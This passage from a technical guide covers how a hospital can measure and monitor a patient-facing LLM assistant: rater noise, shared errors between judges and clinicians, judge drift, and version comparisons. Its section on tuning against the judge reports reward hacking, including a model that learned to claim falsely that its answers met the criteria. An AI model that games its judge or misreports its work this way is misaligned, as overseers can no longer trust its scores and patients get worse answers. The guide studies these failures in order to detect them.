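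When two clinicians rate the same answers, their verdicts share T but not the noise, so the correlation between their verdicts equals R. That correlation was 0.62 for the two clinicians who rated the same 50 answers.

The best possible function would return T itself. Since the noise is unrelated to T, the covariance of T and Y is simply Var(T), and the correlation between them is

Var(T) / √[Var(T) × Var(Y)] = √R

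The clinicians' ratings have a reliability of 0.62, so a feedback function's correlation with single verdicts cannot exceed 0.79 unless the function also predicts the noise in those verdicts.

Averaging the verdicts of *k* clinicians leaves Var(T) unchanged and divides the noise variance by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore R / [R + (1 − R)/*k*], which simplifies to the Spearman-Brown formula:

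Rₖ = *k*R / [1 + (*k* − 1)R]

| Clinicians per answer | Reliability of their average | Ceiling on correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The hospital's function has a correlation of 0.61 with single verdicts, which is 78% of the ceiling. It explains 38% of the variation in verdicts. Another 38% is noise that no function could explain, and the remaining 24% is room for improvement. These figures are rough because, with 50 doubly rated answers, the true reliability could be anywhere from about 0.41 to 0.77, and the ceiling from 0.64 to 0.88. A function that returns only a pass or a fail will also stay somewhat below the ceiling, because its output can't show, for example, that 60% of clinicians would pass an answer.

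The ceiling also explains how LLM judges can come closer to experts' scores than other experts do. A second clinician's scores contain noise too and reach a correlation of 0.62, whereas a function without noise could reach 0.79, with the advantage coming only from its consistency.

If the hospital only wants a pass rate, it should have clinicians rate more answers once each rather than fewer answers several times. Rating 200 answers once gives a standard error of 3.2 points, while rating 67 answers three times costs about the same and gives 4.8 points. Repeated ratings are worth paying for on a subset of answers, to measure how reliable the clinicians are.

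The formula assumes that every answer has the same number of ratings and that all answers are equally noisy. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) drops both assumptions. It estimates the noise for each item from the spread of its ratings, then subtracts the average from the total variance to get the variance of T. The method needs at least three ratings per item and about 50 items. Cumlin tested it by splitting the ratings in half in four datasets of speech, films and music. The square of the ceiling should equal the correlation between the halves, and it was close in every dataset. The largest gap was 0.258 against 0.297.

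Cumlin also shows how a ceiling helps a team interpret a weak result. A model that predicts speech quality had a correlation of 0.87 with listeners overall, against a ceiling of 0.95. On clips with bursts of distortion, its correlation fell to 0.39 and the ceiling fell to 0.70. The listeners were less reliable on those clips, but the model was also further below the ceiling. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports a more extreme case. The reliability of one person's rating of how safe a street looks was 0.138, so the ceiling for single ratings was 0.37. Averaging the ratings for each image, with a mean of 7.4 ratings per image, doubled the ceiling to 0.74. The model's correlation of 0.26 was still only about a third of that, so unreliable ratings alone don't explain the weak result.

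### Systematic error

Suppose clinicians pass 20% of the answers that the note doesn't support and fail 5% of those it does. If *t* is the share of answers that the note really supports, clinicians pass

0.95*t* + 0.20(1 − *t*) = 0.20 + 0.75*t*

A pass rate of 70% then means that *t* is 0.50/0.75, or 66.7%. The clinicians are 3.3 points too generous overall. Like the function's error, theirs depends on how good the assistant is:

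| Answers the note supports | Answers clinicians pass | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 57.5% | +7.5 points |
| 66.7% | 70% | +3.3 points |
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 87.5% | −2.5 points |

Clinicians also understate changes, since a real improvement of 10 points would raise their pass rate by only 7.5.

More automatic scores cannot close this gap, because the correction treats the clinicians' verdicts as the truth. The hospital's interval of 65.8% to 76.1% includes the true pass rate of 66.7% only because it is wide. As the hospital collects more ratings and scores, the interval will narrow around the clinicians' pass rate and eventually exclude the true one.

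Agreement between clinicians doesn't reveal the problem either. Two clinicians who made these mistakes independently would agree on 83% of answers, close to the 84% the hospital observed, while two who always made the same mistakes would agree on every answer. The pass rate would be 3.3 points too high in both cases. Even if their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of three clinicians would still pass almost 70% of answers, because it would prevent many wrong passes but also nearly all the wrong failures that had partly offset them.

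### Mistakes that raters tend to miss

Raters can miss factual errors in text that sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in tones ranging from cautious to authoritative. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully marked a subset themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was largest for authoritative texts and smallest for cautious ones. The researchers used their own labels as the standard, which is a weakness because they knew what they were testing.

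Factual errors were even harder to detect from overall scores. When other crowdworkers rated quality from 1 to 5, refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Raters also confused the criteria. They marked an answer as less factual when it belonged to a different question, although an irrelevant answer can still be true.

The models in that study are long out of date, but in later experiments people also judged by tone. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged whether an AI system had placed puzzle pieces correctly. Its moves seemed less correct to them when its messages were hedged. People became better at telling right moves from wrong ones when the researchers added hedges to moves they knew to be wrong, but this benefit didn't appear in the same way when the hedges were based on the system's own uncertainty.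 *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the concern beyond English.

Wrong answers can be more convincing than right ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw neither sources nor an explanation agreed with 78.2% of a model's wrong answers and 67.2% of its right ones. They were also more confident about the wrong ones and spent less time on them. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so these rates don't apply to ordinary questions. But an evaluation that selects hard cases may include questions of the same kind.

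Experts miss errors too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on topics from their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly, although their full pay depended on passing. Four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so many of the specialists' mistakes must have been missed errors. The hospital's clinicians should do much better, because they can compare an answer with a discharge note in minutes, whereas checking one of the research claims can take hours. Even so, Cecil and Freedman (2026) found in *Beyond Majority Vote* that people who annotated medical chatbot answers in a single pass often missed factual errors that later reviewers confirmed.

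*For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, points out that omissions are particularly hard to notice because the reader has to think of something that isn't there. The hospital's accuracy criterion doesn't cover omissions, but its helpfulness criterion does, since an answer fails if it leaves out a medicine the patient needs. Clinicians should therefore list what an answer ought to contain before they read it.

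### Errors that raters and function share

A function that makes the same mistakes as the raters looks better than it is. Take 300 answers, of which the note supports 200. The clinicians pass 190 of these and 20 of the 100 unsupported ones. The hospital compares three functions with them:

| Function | Verdicts that are really correct | Agreement with clinicians | Pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
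| Errs as often as clinicians, but independently | 90% | 83% | 70% |
| Makes exactly the clinicians' mistakes | 90% | 100% | 70% |
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 90% | 66.7% |

A hospital that chose the function agreeing most with its clinicians would pick one that copies their mistakes over one that makes none. The correction would raise the perfect function's pass rate by 3.3 points, from the true 66.7% to an incorrect 70%. With the copying function, each automatic score would provide as much information as a clinician's rating, so 2,200 scored answers would give an interval of about 68% to 72%, which looks very precise but excludes the true rate.

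LLM judges seem to share some of people's weaknesses. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) describes experiments by Wu and Aji in which both people and LLM judges rewarded well-written answers and overlooked or played down their factual errors. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) warns that judges may give high scores to subtle mistakes stated confidently. If the assistant confidently but wrongly writes "Each dose is 5 mg", the clinician and the judge may both accept it.

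*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 machine-written drafts of hospital notes, which found six omissions. When six physicians wrote the same notes by hand, they left out the same items in 21 of 36 cases. The researchers took this as a sign that the items were unimportant, which may be right. But if an item did matter, physicians who would have left it out themselves would be unlikely to notice that it was missing from a draft.

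Developers can also create shared errors. A classifier trained on clinicians' ratings learns their mistakes along with their standards, and a model judge may do the same if its prompt includes rated answers. The easiest way to create shared errors is to show raters a model's verdict. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowdworkers who labelled the themes in conversations about vaccines and city life. Only some of them saw labels suggested by a model. Five people labelled each text, and the majority's choice became the standard.

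GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.47 on the New York conversations when measured against labels from people who had seen no suggestions, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons. When the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose rose from 8% to 38%. One theme, basing decisions on data, went from 4 occurrences to 19. People who saw the suggestions were no faster but felt more confident.

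Some of the suggestions may have been correct, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that experts might resist them better than crowdworkers do. Even so, a team that collects ratings this way can't use them to measure how well the model agrees with people.

### Reliable ratings of the wrong thing

Raters can agree closely with each other and still measure something the team didn't ask for. The clearest evidence comes from SummEval, a dataset of human ratings for 1,600 summaries, with 16 systems each summarising 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers received the same instructions and scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

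Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one LLM judge, Qwen2.5 32B, with each group. The ranges cover the four qualities:

| | Experts | Crowdworkers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's correlation with the group's average | 0.43 to 0.61 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Reliability of the group's average | 0.71 to 0.96 | 0.82 to 0.83 |
| Variation explained by which system wrote the summary | 18% to 34% | about 1% |

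The same judge would have seemed reasonably good to a team with only the experts' ratings and useless to one with only the crowdworkers' ratings. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, so the judge itself doesn't explain the difference. Narayanan tested six versions of the model, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest. Average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06.

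Noise doesn't explain it either, because both groups' averages were reliable. The crowdworkers' ratings had a reliability of 0.83, which gives a ceiling of 0.91, so a team that checked only reliability would have found nothing wrong. Their scores varied with the article but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, so they were responding consistently to something that all 16 summaries of an article shared.

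The last row of the table is the diagnostic that Narayanan proposes. It is called eta squared (η²):

η² = variation between the systems' average scores / total variation in scores

The team shuffles the system names among the summaries many times and recalculates η² to see what value chance alone would produce, which is about 0.009 in SummEval. The crowdworkers' values were close to this, from 0.006 to 0.012, so their ratings could not help anyone choose between the systems.

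A high η² is necessary for ranking systems but doesn't prove that raters measure the right thing. Raters who preferred long summaries would also produce a high η² when comparing a wordy system with a brief one. The diagnostic doesn't help a team that has only one system, but the hospital could adapt it by altering the dose in some answers and checking whether clinicians rate the altered answers lower than the originals.

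The study doesn't establish why the groups differed, or which was right. The experts saw each other's scores in a second round, so they differed from the crowdworkers in procedure as well as in skill. The comparison also rests on one dataset, one family of models and one prompt. Of the 13 datasets Narayanan examined, only SummEval allowed the test on individual outputs, because the others lacked information it requires. Many combine or select their ratings before release, which removes the evidence of disagreement between groups of raters.

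Users' ratings can be inaccurate because they reflect what people expected. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. A web page first introduced the model accurately, as a better model or as a weaker one. Everyone then used it to create an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

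People who had read an inflated description of the model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before using it, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an understated one. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used, and the description made no clear difference to it. That quality did not predict how people's opinions of the model changed. Opinions improved if the model had met people's expectations (standardised effects of 0.47 and 0.50 on the two scales used) and if they felt more capable of working with it (0.47 and 0.36).

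Part of this contrast may come from noise. GPT-5 scored the quality of the work, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.30 with people's scores, about the same as between two people. Noise this large would obscure a real link between quality and opinion. The scores were still good enough to detect differences between the models, so noise probably doesn't explain the whole contrast. The study also covers only a single session, and people who say a tool met their expectations will tend to rate it well.

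If the hospital announces a "much smarter" assistant, the thumbs-up rate may change even if the answers haven't. Morabito and colleagues recommend either hiding which model people are using or asking them beforehand what they expect, so that the analysis can account for their expectations. Hiding the model only works if people can't recognise it from its style.

### When more than one verdict is reasonable

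Some disagreement arises because more than one verdict is reasonable, not because a rater was careless or mistaken. Suppose a note lists a medicine as "once a day" and the assistant writes "take it in the morning". A clinician could see good reasons both to pass the answer and to fail it. If the form allows only one verdict, the clinician has to pick one, and the hospital won't know that the other also seemed acceptable.

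Suppose ten clinicians read that answer. Four would accept only a pass, three would accept only a fail, and three consider either verdict reasonable. If those three choose to pass it, the majority passes it by seven to three. If they choose to fail it, the majority fails it by six to four. The majority verdict changes even though the clinicians' opinions are the same in both cases. A judge that also rates either verdict as reasonable, but gives the opposite one from those three, will look wrong when compared with the majority.

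Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied how this affects the choice of a judge, using 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models. They compared the usual forced-choice method, in which raters must pick one option, with a method in which raters mark every option they consider reasonable. Judges chosen by forced choice performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with the fuller ratings, though the two methods sometimes chose the same judge.

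The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often a person who chose one option would also have accepted the other. They varied this rate and found that forced choice did more harm when the rate was higher. They also prove that forced choices alone are not enough to recover people's full opinions, because many different sets of opinions would produce the same choices.

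They recommend removing ambiguity from the criterion where possible, for example by adding a "maybe" option and stating when to use it. If ambiguity remains, they recommend that raters mark every verdict they find reasonable. A team that already has ratings limited to one verdict per item can collect both kinds of rating for a small subset. In their tests, doing this for 100 items worked almost as well as having raters mark every reasonable verdict for all items. Marking several verdicts takes more thought, so it may cost more per item.

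The hospital can settle most disagreements about accuracy with a rule, such as "fail any time of day that the note doesn't give." But no rule will make patients agree about helpfulness, because an explanation that suits one may confuse another. A helpfulness rate of 70% could mean that everyone is satisfied with the same 70% of answers, or that every answer satisfies 70% of patients. The hospital should repair the bad answers in the first case, but may need to offer different explanations to different people in the second. The average doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the hospital should also report how often raters disagree, and about which answers.

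If disagreement is treated as information, the function should predict the share of people who would pass an answer instead of one right verdict. The ceiling on its correlation with a single verdict remains. This approach doesn't suit disagreements over facts, because if one clinician reads 2.5 mg in the note and another reads 5 mg, one of them is wrong.

### Raising the limit

A function can be more accurate than the people it is compared with, especially on facts that a program can check. A rule that compares the dose in the answer with the dose in the note isn't affected by fatigue or a confident tone. People and models also have different weaknesses. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels stating who wrote an argument biased people's judgements of its logic more than language models' judgements. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what texts reveal about their authors, a model identified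 some examples that annotators had missed. One was an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian.

Agreement with raters can't show that a function is better than they are, because each of their mistakes it avoids counts as a disagreement. The hospital needs answers whose correct verdicts it already knows. It could extend the earlier test with altered doses by having clinicians and the function judge a mix of altered and unaltered answers, with no clinician seeing both versions of an answer. If the function catches more altered doses than the clinicians do without rejecting more correct ones, it is better at that task.

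Carefully reviewing labels a second time can also improve them for real answers. Huang and colleagues had a model submit evidence whenever it disagreed with a specialist's label, and a specialist decided whether that evidence was stronger than the reasons for the existing label. After four rounds with increasingly capable models, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims had risen from 60.8% to 90.9%. The specialists also had several chances to consider the claims, which may explain part of the improvement.

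This seems to contradict the experiment in which suggestions misled crowdworkers, but the tasks were very different. The crowdworkers saw only labels for questions with no definite answer, while the specialists saw evidence for claims they could check. It seems likely that evidence helps raters and that labels alone mainly sway them, but neither study compared the two directly. As a sensible precaution, *WhoSaidIt* shows annotators the model's output only after they have recorded their own judgement.

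Models can also help find errors that people then confirm. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports that existing human notes on faulty summaries often left out errors. The researchers told a model to flag anything suspicious, even if that produced many false alarms, and reviewed its suggestions themselves. They sometimes couldn't decide whether a suggestion was an error. Cecil and Freedman also found that an LLM judge uncovered additional errors in medical answers but missed some that annotators had caught. A team therefore needs to collect possible errors from both models and people.

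Expert review reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. *For the record* cites a study in which human review of notes produced by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In the emergency department audit, one of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed this, but the least experienced left it in. One example is far too few to estimate how often physicians catch invented statements.

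The hospital can apply the same idea to its rated sample by asking a senior pharmacist to rate some of the answers again, with more time and without seeing the clinicians' verdicts. It should draw these answers at random from both the passes and the failures. If the pharmacist rechecked only the 31 answers on which the function and the clinicians disagreed, every changed verdict would increase the agreement between them, and the mistakes they share would remain. Relying on a model's challenges has the same limitation, because the model flags only labels that differ from its own.

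Suppose the pharmacist rechecks 70 of the 140 passes and 30 of the 60 failures. At the error rates assumed above, about 7 of the passes would turn out to be unsupported and about 3 of the failures supported. Reversing the same share of all the clinicians' verdicts would lower the pass rate from 70% to 66%. The standard error of this 4-point adjustment is 3 points, so 100 rechecks couldn't establish that the clinicians are too lenient. Halving the standard error would take about 400 rechecks, twice the number of answers the clinicians have rated. For now, the hospital should describe its 70.9% as the share of answers that clinicians would pass, and use the rechecks to find out which mistakes the clinicians overlook.

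## Comparing versions and monitoring an application in use

The hospital's 70.9% describes one version of the assistant. When the developers rewrite its prompt or move it to a newer model, they will want to know whether the answers have improved. The function can score the new version's answers overnight, but clinicians have checked the function only on the old version's answers.

### When the new version's mistakes are subtler

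Suppose clinicians would pass 70% of the answers from either version. Many of the old version's mistakes were wrong doses, and the function caught 60% of that version's bad answers. The new version copies doses correctly but adds plausible reasons that aren't in the note, such as "Stop amlodipine, because ramipril replaces it." The function still passes 95% of good answers but now catches only 40% of bad ones.

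| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians' pass rate | 70% | 70% |
| Function's sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Function's specificity | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Function's pass rate | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Rogan-Gladen with the old error rates | 70% | 81% |

The last figure is (0.845 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.55. The hospital would report an 11-point gain that doesn't exist. The correction makes the comparison worse because the raw scores differ by only 6 points, and dividing by J nearly doubles the difference.

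Reusing the old ratings in the other formulas causes a smaller error here. PPI would report 76% and tuned PPI about 74%. But with the old ratings, tuned PPI would also report a real 10-point gain as only about 3 points. No formula can solve the problem from the scores alone, because a real improvement of 11 points with unchanged error rates would produce the same 84.5%.

### Fiedler's study of shared corrections

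Using one model's error rates to correct another model's scores saves ratings, and it works if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, worked out what happens when it doesn't. In large samples, the error in the corrected pass rate is

[θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / J

where θ is the new model's true pass rate and J is the value measured on the old one. For the hospital, this is 0.3 × 0.20 / 0.55, or 10.9 points.

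Fiedler proposes ΔJ, the difference between the judge's J on the two models, as a warning sign. The hospital's ΔJ is 0.35 − 0.55, or −0.20. A ΔJ near zero doesn't rule out a problem, though. If sensitivity fell by 0.10 and specificity rose by 0.10, J would stay the same, but the two changes would add up in the formula and make the corrected rate 18 points too low. The hospital therefore needs to compare sensitivity and specificity as well as J.

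In simulations, Fiedler compared two models whose true accuracy differed by five points. With ΔJ at only 0.05, intervals from the shared correction missed the true difference too often even at moderate values of J, and more often as J fell. In a second series, the first model's J was 0.3 and ΔJ rose from 0 to 0.3. When ΔJ reached 0.3, the shared correction was further from the truth than the uncorrected scores. Intervals from tuned PPI with separate ratings for each model contained the true difference close to the intended 95% of the time throughout. Separate ratings removed most of the bias from Rogan-Gladen, but its estimates were often too imprecise to be useful.

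Fiedler then used questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, where the true accuracy is known. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the right one. A random third of the questions supplied the labels for the corrections, and the shared correction used only Qwen's. In biology, Gemma was really 4.8 points better:

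| Gemma's estimated lead in biology (95% interval) | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Tuned PPI, separate | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

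The shared correction put Qwen, the weaker model, far ahead, and its intervals excluded any lead for Gemma. Both judges rejected about a quarter of Gemma's correct answers but almost none of Qwen's. Some of these rejections may have been fair, since a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen with one judge, and 0.18 and 0.53 with the other, so the large ΔJ was a clear warning sign. Tuned PPI correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead. With such weak judges, it relies mostly on the labelled third of the questions, where Gemma may have done unusually well by chance.

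In mathematics the two models were almost tied, with Gemma 0.3 points ahead. The intervals for ΔJ included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and the intervals for both corrected differences excluded a tie. The raw difference between two models can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large overrated both models by 39 points, so the errors cancelled and the raw difference of 2.5 points was almost exactly the true 2.6.

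### What the checks cost

Fiedler recommends that anyone comparing models report the number of ratings and which model's outputs were rated, along with the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J on each model, and ΔJ, with intervals for these estimates. If J is low or ΔJ is large, they should make a weaker claim and not search for the formula that gives the best result.

These checks need human ratings of the new version. If the hospital's clinicians rated 200 new answers, which would take about 33 hours, the 95% interval for ΔJ would run from about −0.38 to −0.02 and just exclude zero. With 100 new ratings it would run from −0.42 to +0.02, and the hospital could miss a change that creates an 11-point error. But 200 new ratings are also enough on their own to estimate the new version's pass rate, so sharing a correction saves no ratings the first time. It can save ratings later if a judge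 has proved stable over several versions of the same application.

Even with 200 ratings for each version and tuned PPI, the hospital would know the difference between their pass rates only to within about 8 points. Giving both versions the same questions helps, because hard questions tend to be hard for both. If the clinicians' verdicts on the paired answers were correlated at 0.5, pairing would halve the variance of the difference between the two human pass rates. A bootstrap then has to resample questions, keeping each pair of answers together.

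### How judges age

A judge can become outdated when the models it grades improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to tell correct solutions to mathematics problems from incorrect ones. They trained the judges on solutions from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and tested them on solutions from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points across all nine combinations of three judge models and three training methods.

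Judges trained on newer solutions scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on the same test, so outdated training explains at least part of the drop. Newer models' mistakes may also be harder for any judge to spot. Training the old judges further on newer solutions worked about as well as retraining from scratch for two of the three models tested. The judges also scored up to 10 points lower on problems that weren't in their training data.

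It is hard to predict whether a feedback function will overrate or underrate a new version. In the worked example, the function overrates it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves. They overrated less accurate models because they made some of the same mistakes. If the assistant moves to a model stronger than its judge, the judge's ratings could therefore hide a real improvement.

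The judge may also change when a provider updates or withdraws it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three judges score the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma was stricter on specially built test items, but on ordinary proposals the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each one. It could still tell good computer code from bad.

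Each fault needs a different response. If all scores have moved by a similar amount, a team can recalibrate them. If the order of the outputs has changed, the team has to score everything again or keep the old judge. If nearly all scores are identical, it shouldn't use the new judge. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls to find out which case applies. They set the thresholds after seeing most of their data, but the audit later correctly diagnosed a change from GPT-5.4 to the stricter GPT-5.5.

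Checking a new judge costs much less than checking a new assistant. The hospital can run the new judge on its 200 rated answers for about $10 and recalculate sensitivity and specificity. It needs no new ratings as long as those answers still resemble the ones the assistant gives now.

### A monitoring routine

An application can get worse without a new release, for example because patients ask different questions or a supplier changes a model. The hospital could combine four checks:

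1. Score every answer with the function and track its pass rate.
2. Have clinicians rate 50 randomly chosen answers each month, without seeing the function's verdicts.
3. Run the function every week on a fixed set of 200 rated answers.
4. Collect a fresh random sample of 200 ratings after any substantial change to the assistant, the function's model or prompt, or the patients who use it.

The monthly ratings take about eight hours. One month's ratings have a margin of error of 13 points either way, so they can reveal only a sharp decline. Combining four months of ratings reduces the margin to about 6 points.

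A change in the assistant can't affect the old answers in the fixed set, so if the function's verdicts on them change, the function has changed. If 12 of the 200 verdicts differ from last week's and 11 of those went from fail to pass, the function has probably become more lenient, since such an uneven split is unlikely to be chance. The set should consist of ordinary answers from the log, because the new Gemma judge shifted more on specially built items. The hospital should also replace some of the answers from time to time so that the set continues to reflect what patients ask.

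The checks are most useful in combination:

| Fixed answers | Function's pass rate on new answers | Clinicians' pass rate | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdicts change | Changes | Steady | The function has changed |
| Steady | Falls | Falls | The assistant has got worse, or the questions have got harder |
| Steady | Changes | Steady | The function misjudges a new kind of answer |
| Steady | Steady | Falls | The function is missing a decline |

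The last case is the most dangerous. If specificity fell to 0.40 while the clinicians' pass rate dropped from 70% to 53%, the function's pass rate would stay at 78.5%. TruEra suggested in 2023 that developers reuse their release tests as alerts on a live application "without relying on costly human feedback". Such alerts can show that something has changed, but they would not go off in this case.

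A team that tests for a change every month will eventually get a false alarm. With a 5% chance each time, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found that a common method, which repeats a standard significance test on the most recent scores, raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated streams where nothing had changed. Li's alternative is a running total that starts at 1. After each fixed item, a program multiplies the total by

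1 + λ(*g*₀ − *g*)

Here *g*₀ is the usual gap between the judge's score and the human score, *g* is the gap just observed, and λ is a weight chosen from earlier items only. A second total with the opposite sign looks for a shift in the other direction. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the chance that a given total ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten, however often the team looks. (With several totals, the threshold has to be higher.)

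Li tested this on a real change of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 fixed items, one rescored for every five new outputs, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 items and one rescored for every 20 outputs, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs for each type of output. When the judge received a stricter prompt instead, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge rather than the application in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers. Li treated the strong judge's scores as the truth about the application, so these results don't show how well the method detects a decline that the judge misses.

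For the application itself, the alarm can also allow for uncertainty in the original failure rate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many automatic ones, as PPI does. Its alarm goes off when the lower limit for the current failure rate exceeds the upper limit for the original rate plus a tolerance. The hospital's original upper limit is about 34%, so with a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm would go off only once the hospital could be confident that more than about 39% of answers now fail. That rule would rarely raise a false alarm but could miss a slow decline for months.

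When an alarm goes off, a clinician should read recent answers, some chosen at random and some that the feedback function marked as failing. The alarm shouldn't automatically restore the old version, because the function may be wrong and the assistant fine.

### Tuning the assistant against the function

Developers try changes to the assistant and keep those that raise the function's pass rate. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. A change that exploits the judge's bias raises the score as surely as one that improves the answer, and is often easier to find. In the worked example, a developer who replaced wrong doses with invented reasons would gain 6 points without making any more answers acceptable to clinicians.

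Wahi saw this happen in software that checks contracts. An automatic optimiser rewrote the prompt to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of keywords that the judge favoured. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the software was no more precise at finding defects.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect over a whole training run. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical questions and rewarded it whenever a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, decided that an answer met a criterion. Three much stronger judges that played no part in the training checked the results. At each check, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had only just begun to count as met. The three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of these new passes at first and 65% by the end.

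The cheap judge gave the model rising scores until about the end of training. But the model's score on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a better training judge, the share of passes that were rejected stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score held up.

The better judge didn't solve the whole problem, because the criteria were incomplete. The strong judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the criteria, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete (up 1.07 on a seven-point scale) but less factually correct (down 0.85) and much less concise (down 2.91). About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% penalised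 errors or unwanted content. The researchers don't prove that this imbalance caused the decline, and they relied on language models for nearly all of the checking. Training also optimises for the criteria much more strongly than a few prompt edits do. Still, the hospital's helpfulness criterion has the same weakness, because adding instructions can only help an answer pass it. The accuracy criterion discourages unsupported additions, since every added statement needs support in the note.

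*Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a constant bias can't explain scores that rise while quality falls. A team that tracks both can therefore tell when tuning has gone wrong, but it needs fresh human ratings to do so. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model had learned to write that its answers met the criteria even when they lacked the required explanation. When a judge regraded the answers and had to quote supporting text, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A stricter judge can expose such false claims, but only people can establish whether patients are better off.

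Developers must therefore keep some questions and ratings out of tuning, for the same reason that the function needed a held-out set. They should finish the new version before running it on questions they haven't seen, and clinicians should then rate the new answers. Ratings of the old answers don't measure the new version's quality, because it didn't produce those answers.

Wahi's system enforces this by revealing only the overall pass rate on the held-out cases. In its largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 tuning cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones, which suggests a real improvement. The held-out pass rate can still leak information if developers check it repeatedly, because the version with the best result may just have been lucky, like the best of many judge prompts, so that version needs one more test on new questions.

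### Deciding whether to release

Software for release decisions usually sets a separate minimum for each quality. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) requires 80% for task success, 95% for safety and 80% for answers that show their evidence. These minimums mean little unless each measured score has a confidence interval. For example, on 40 safety tests, a version with a long-run pass rate of 93% still has a 46% chance of scoring at least 95%.

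Suppose the hospital tests a new version on 300 random questions. Clinicians rate every answer on all three criteria, and the hospital has fixed the rules in advance:

| | Rule | Result | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
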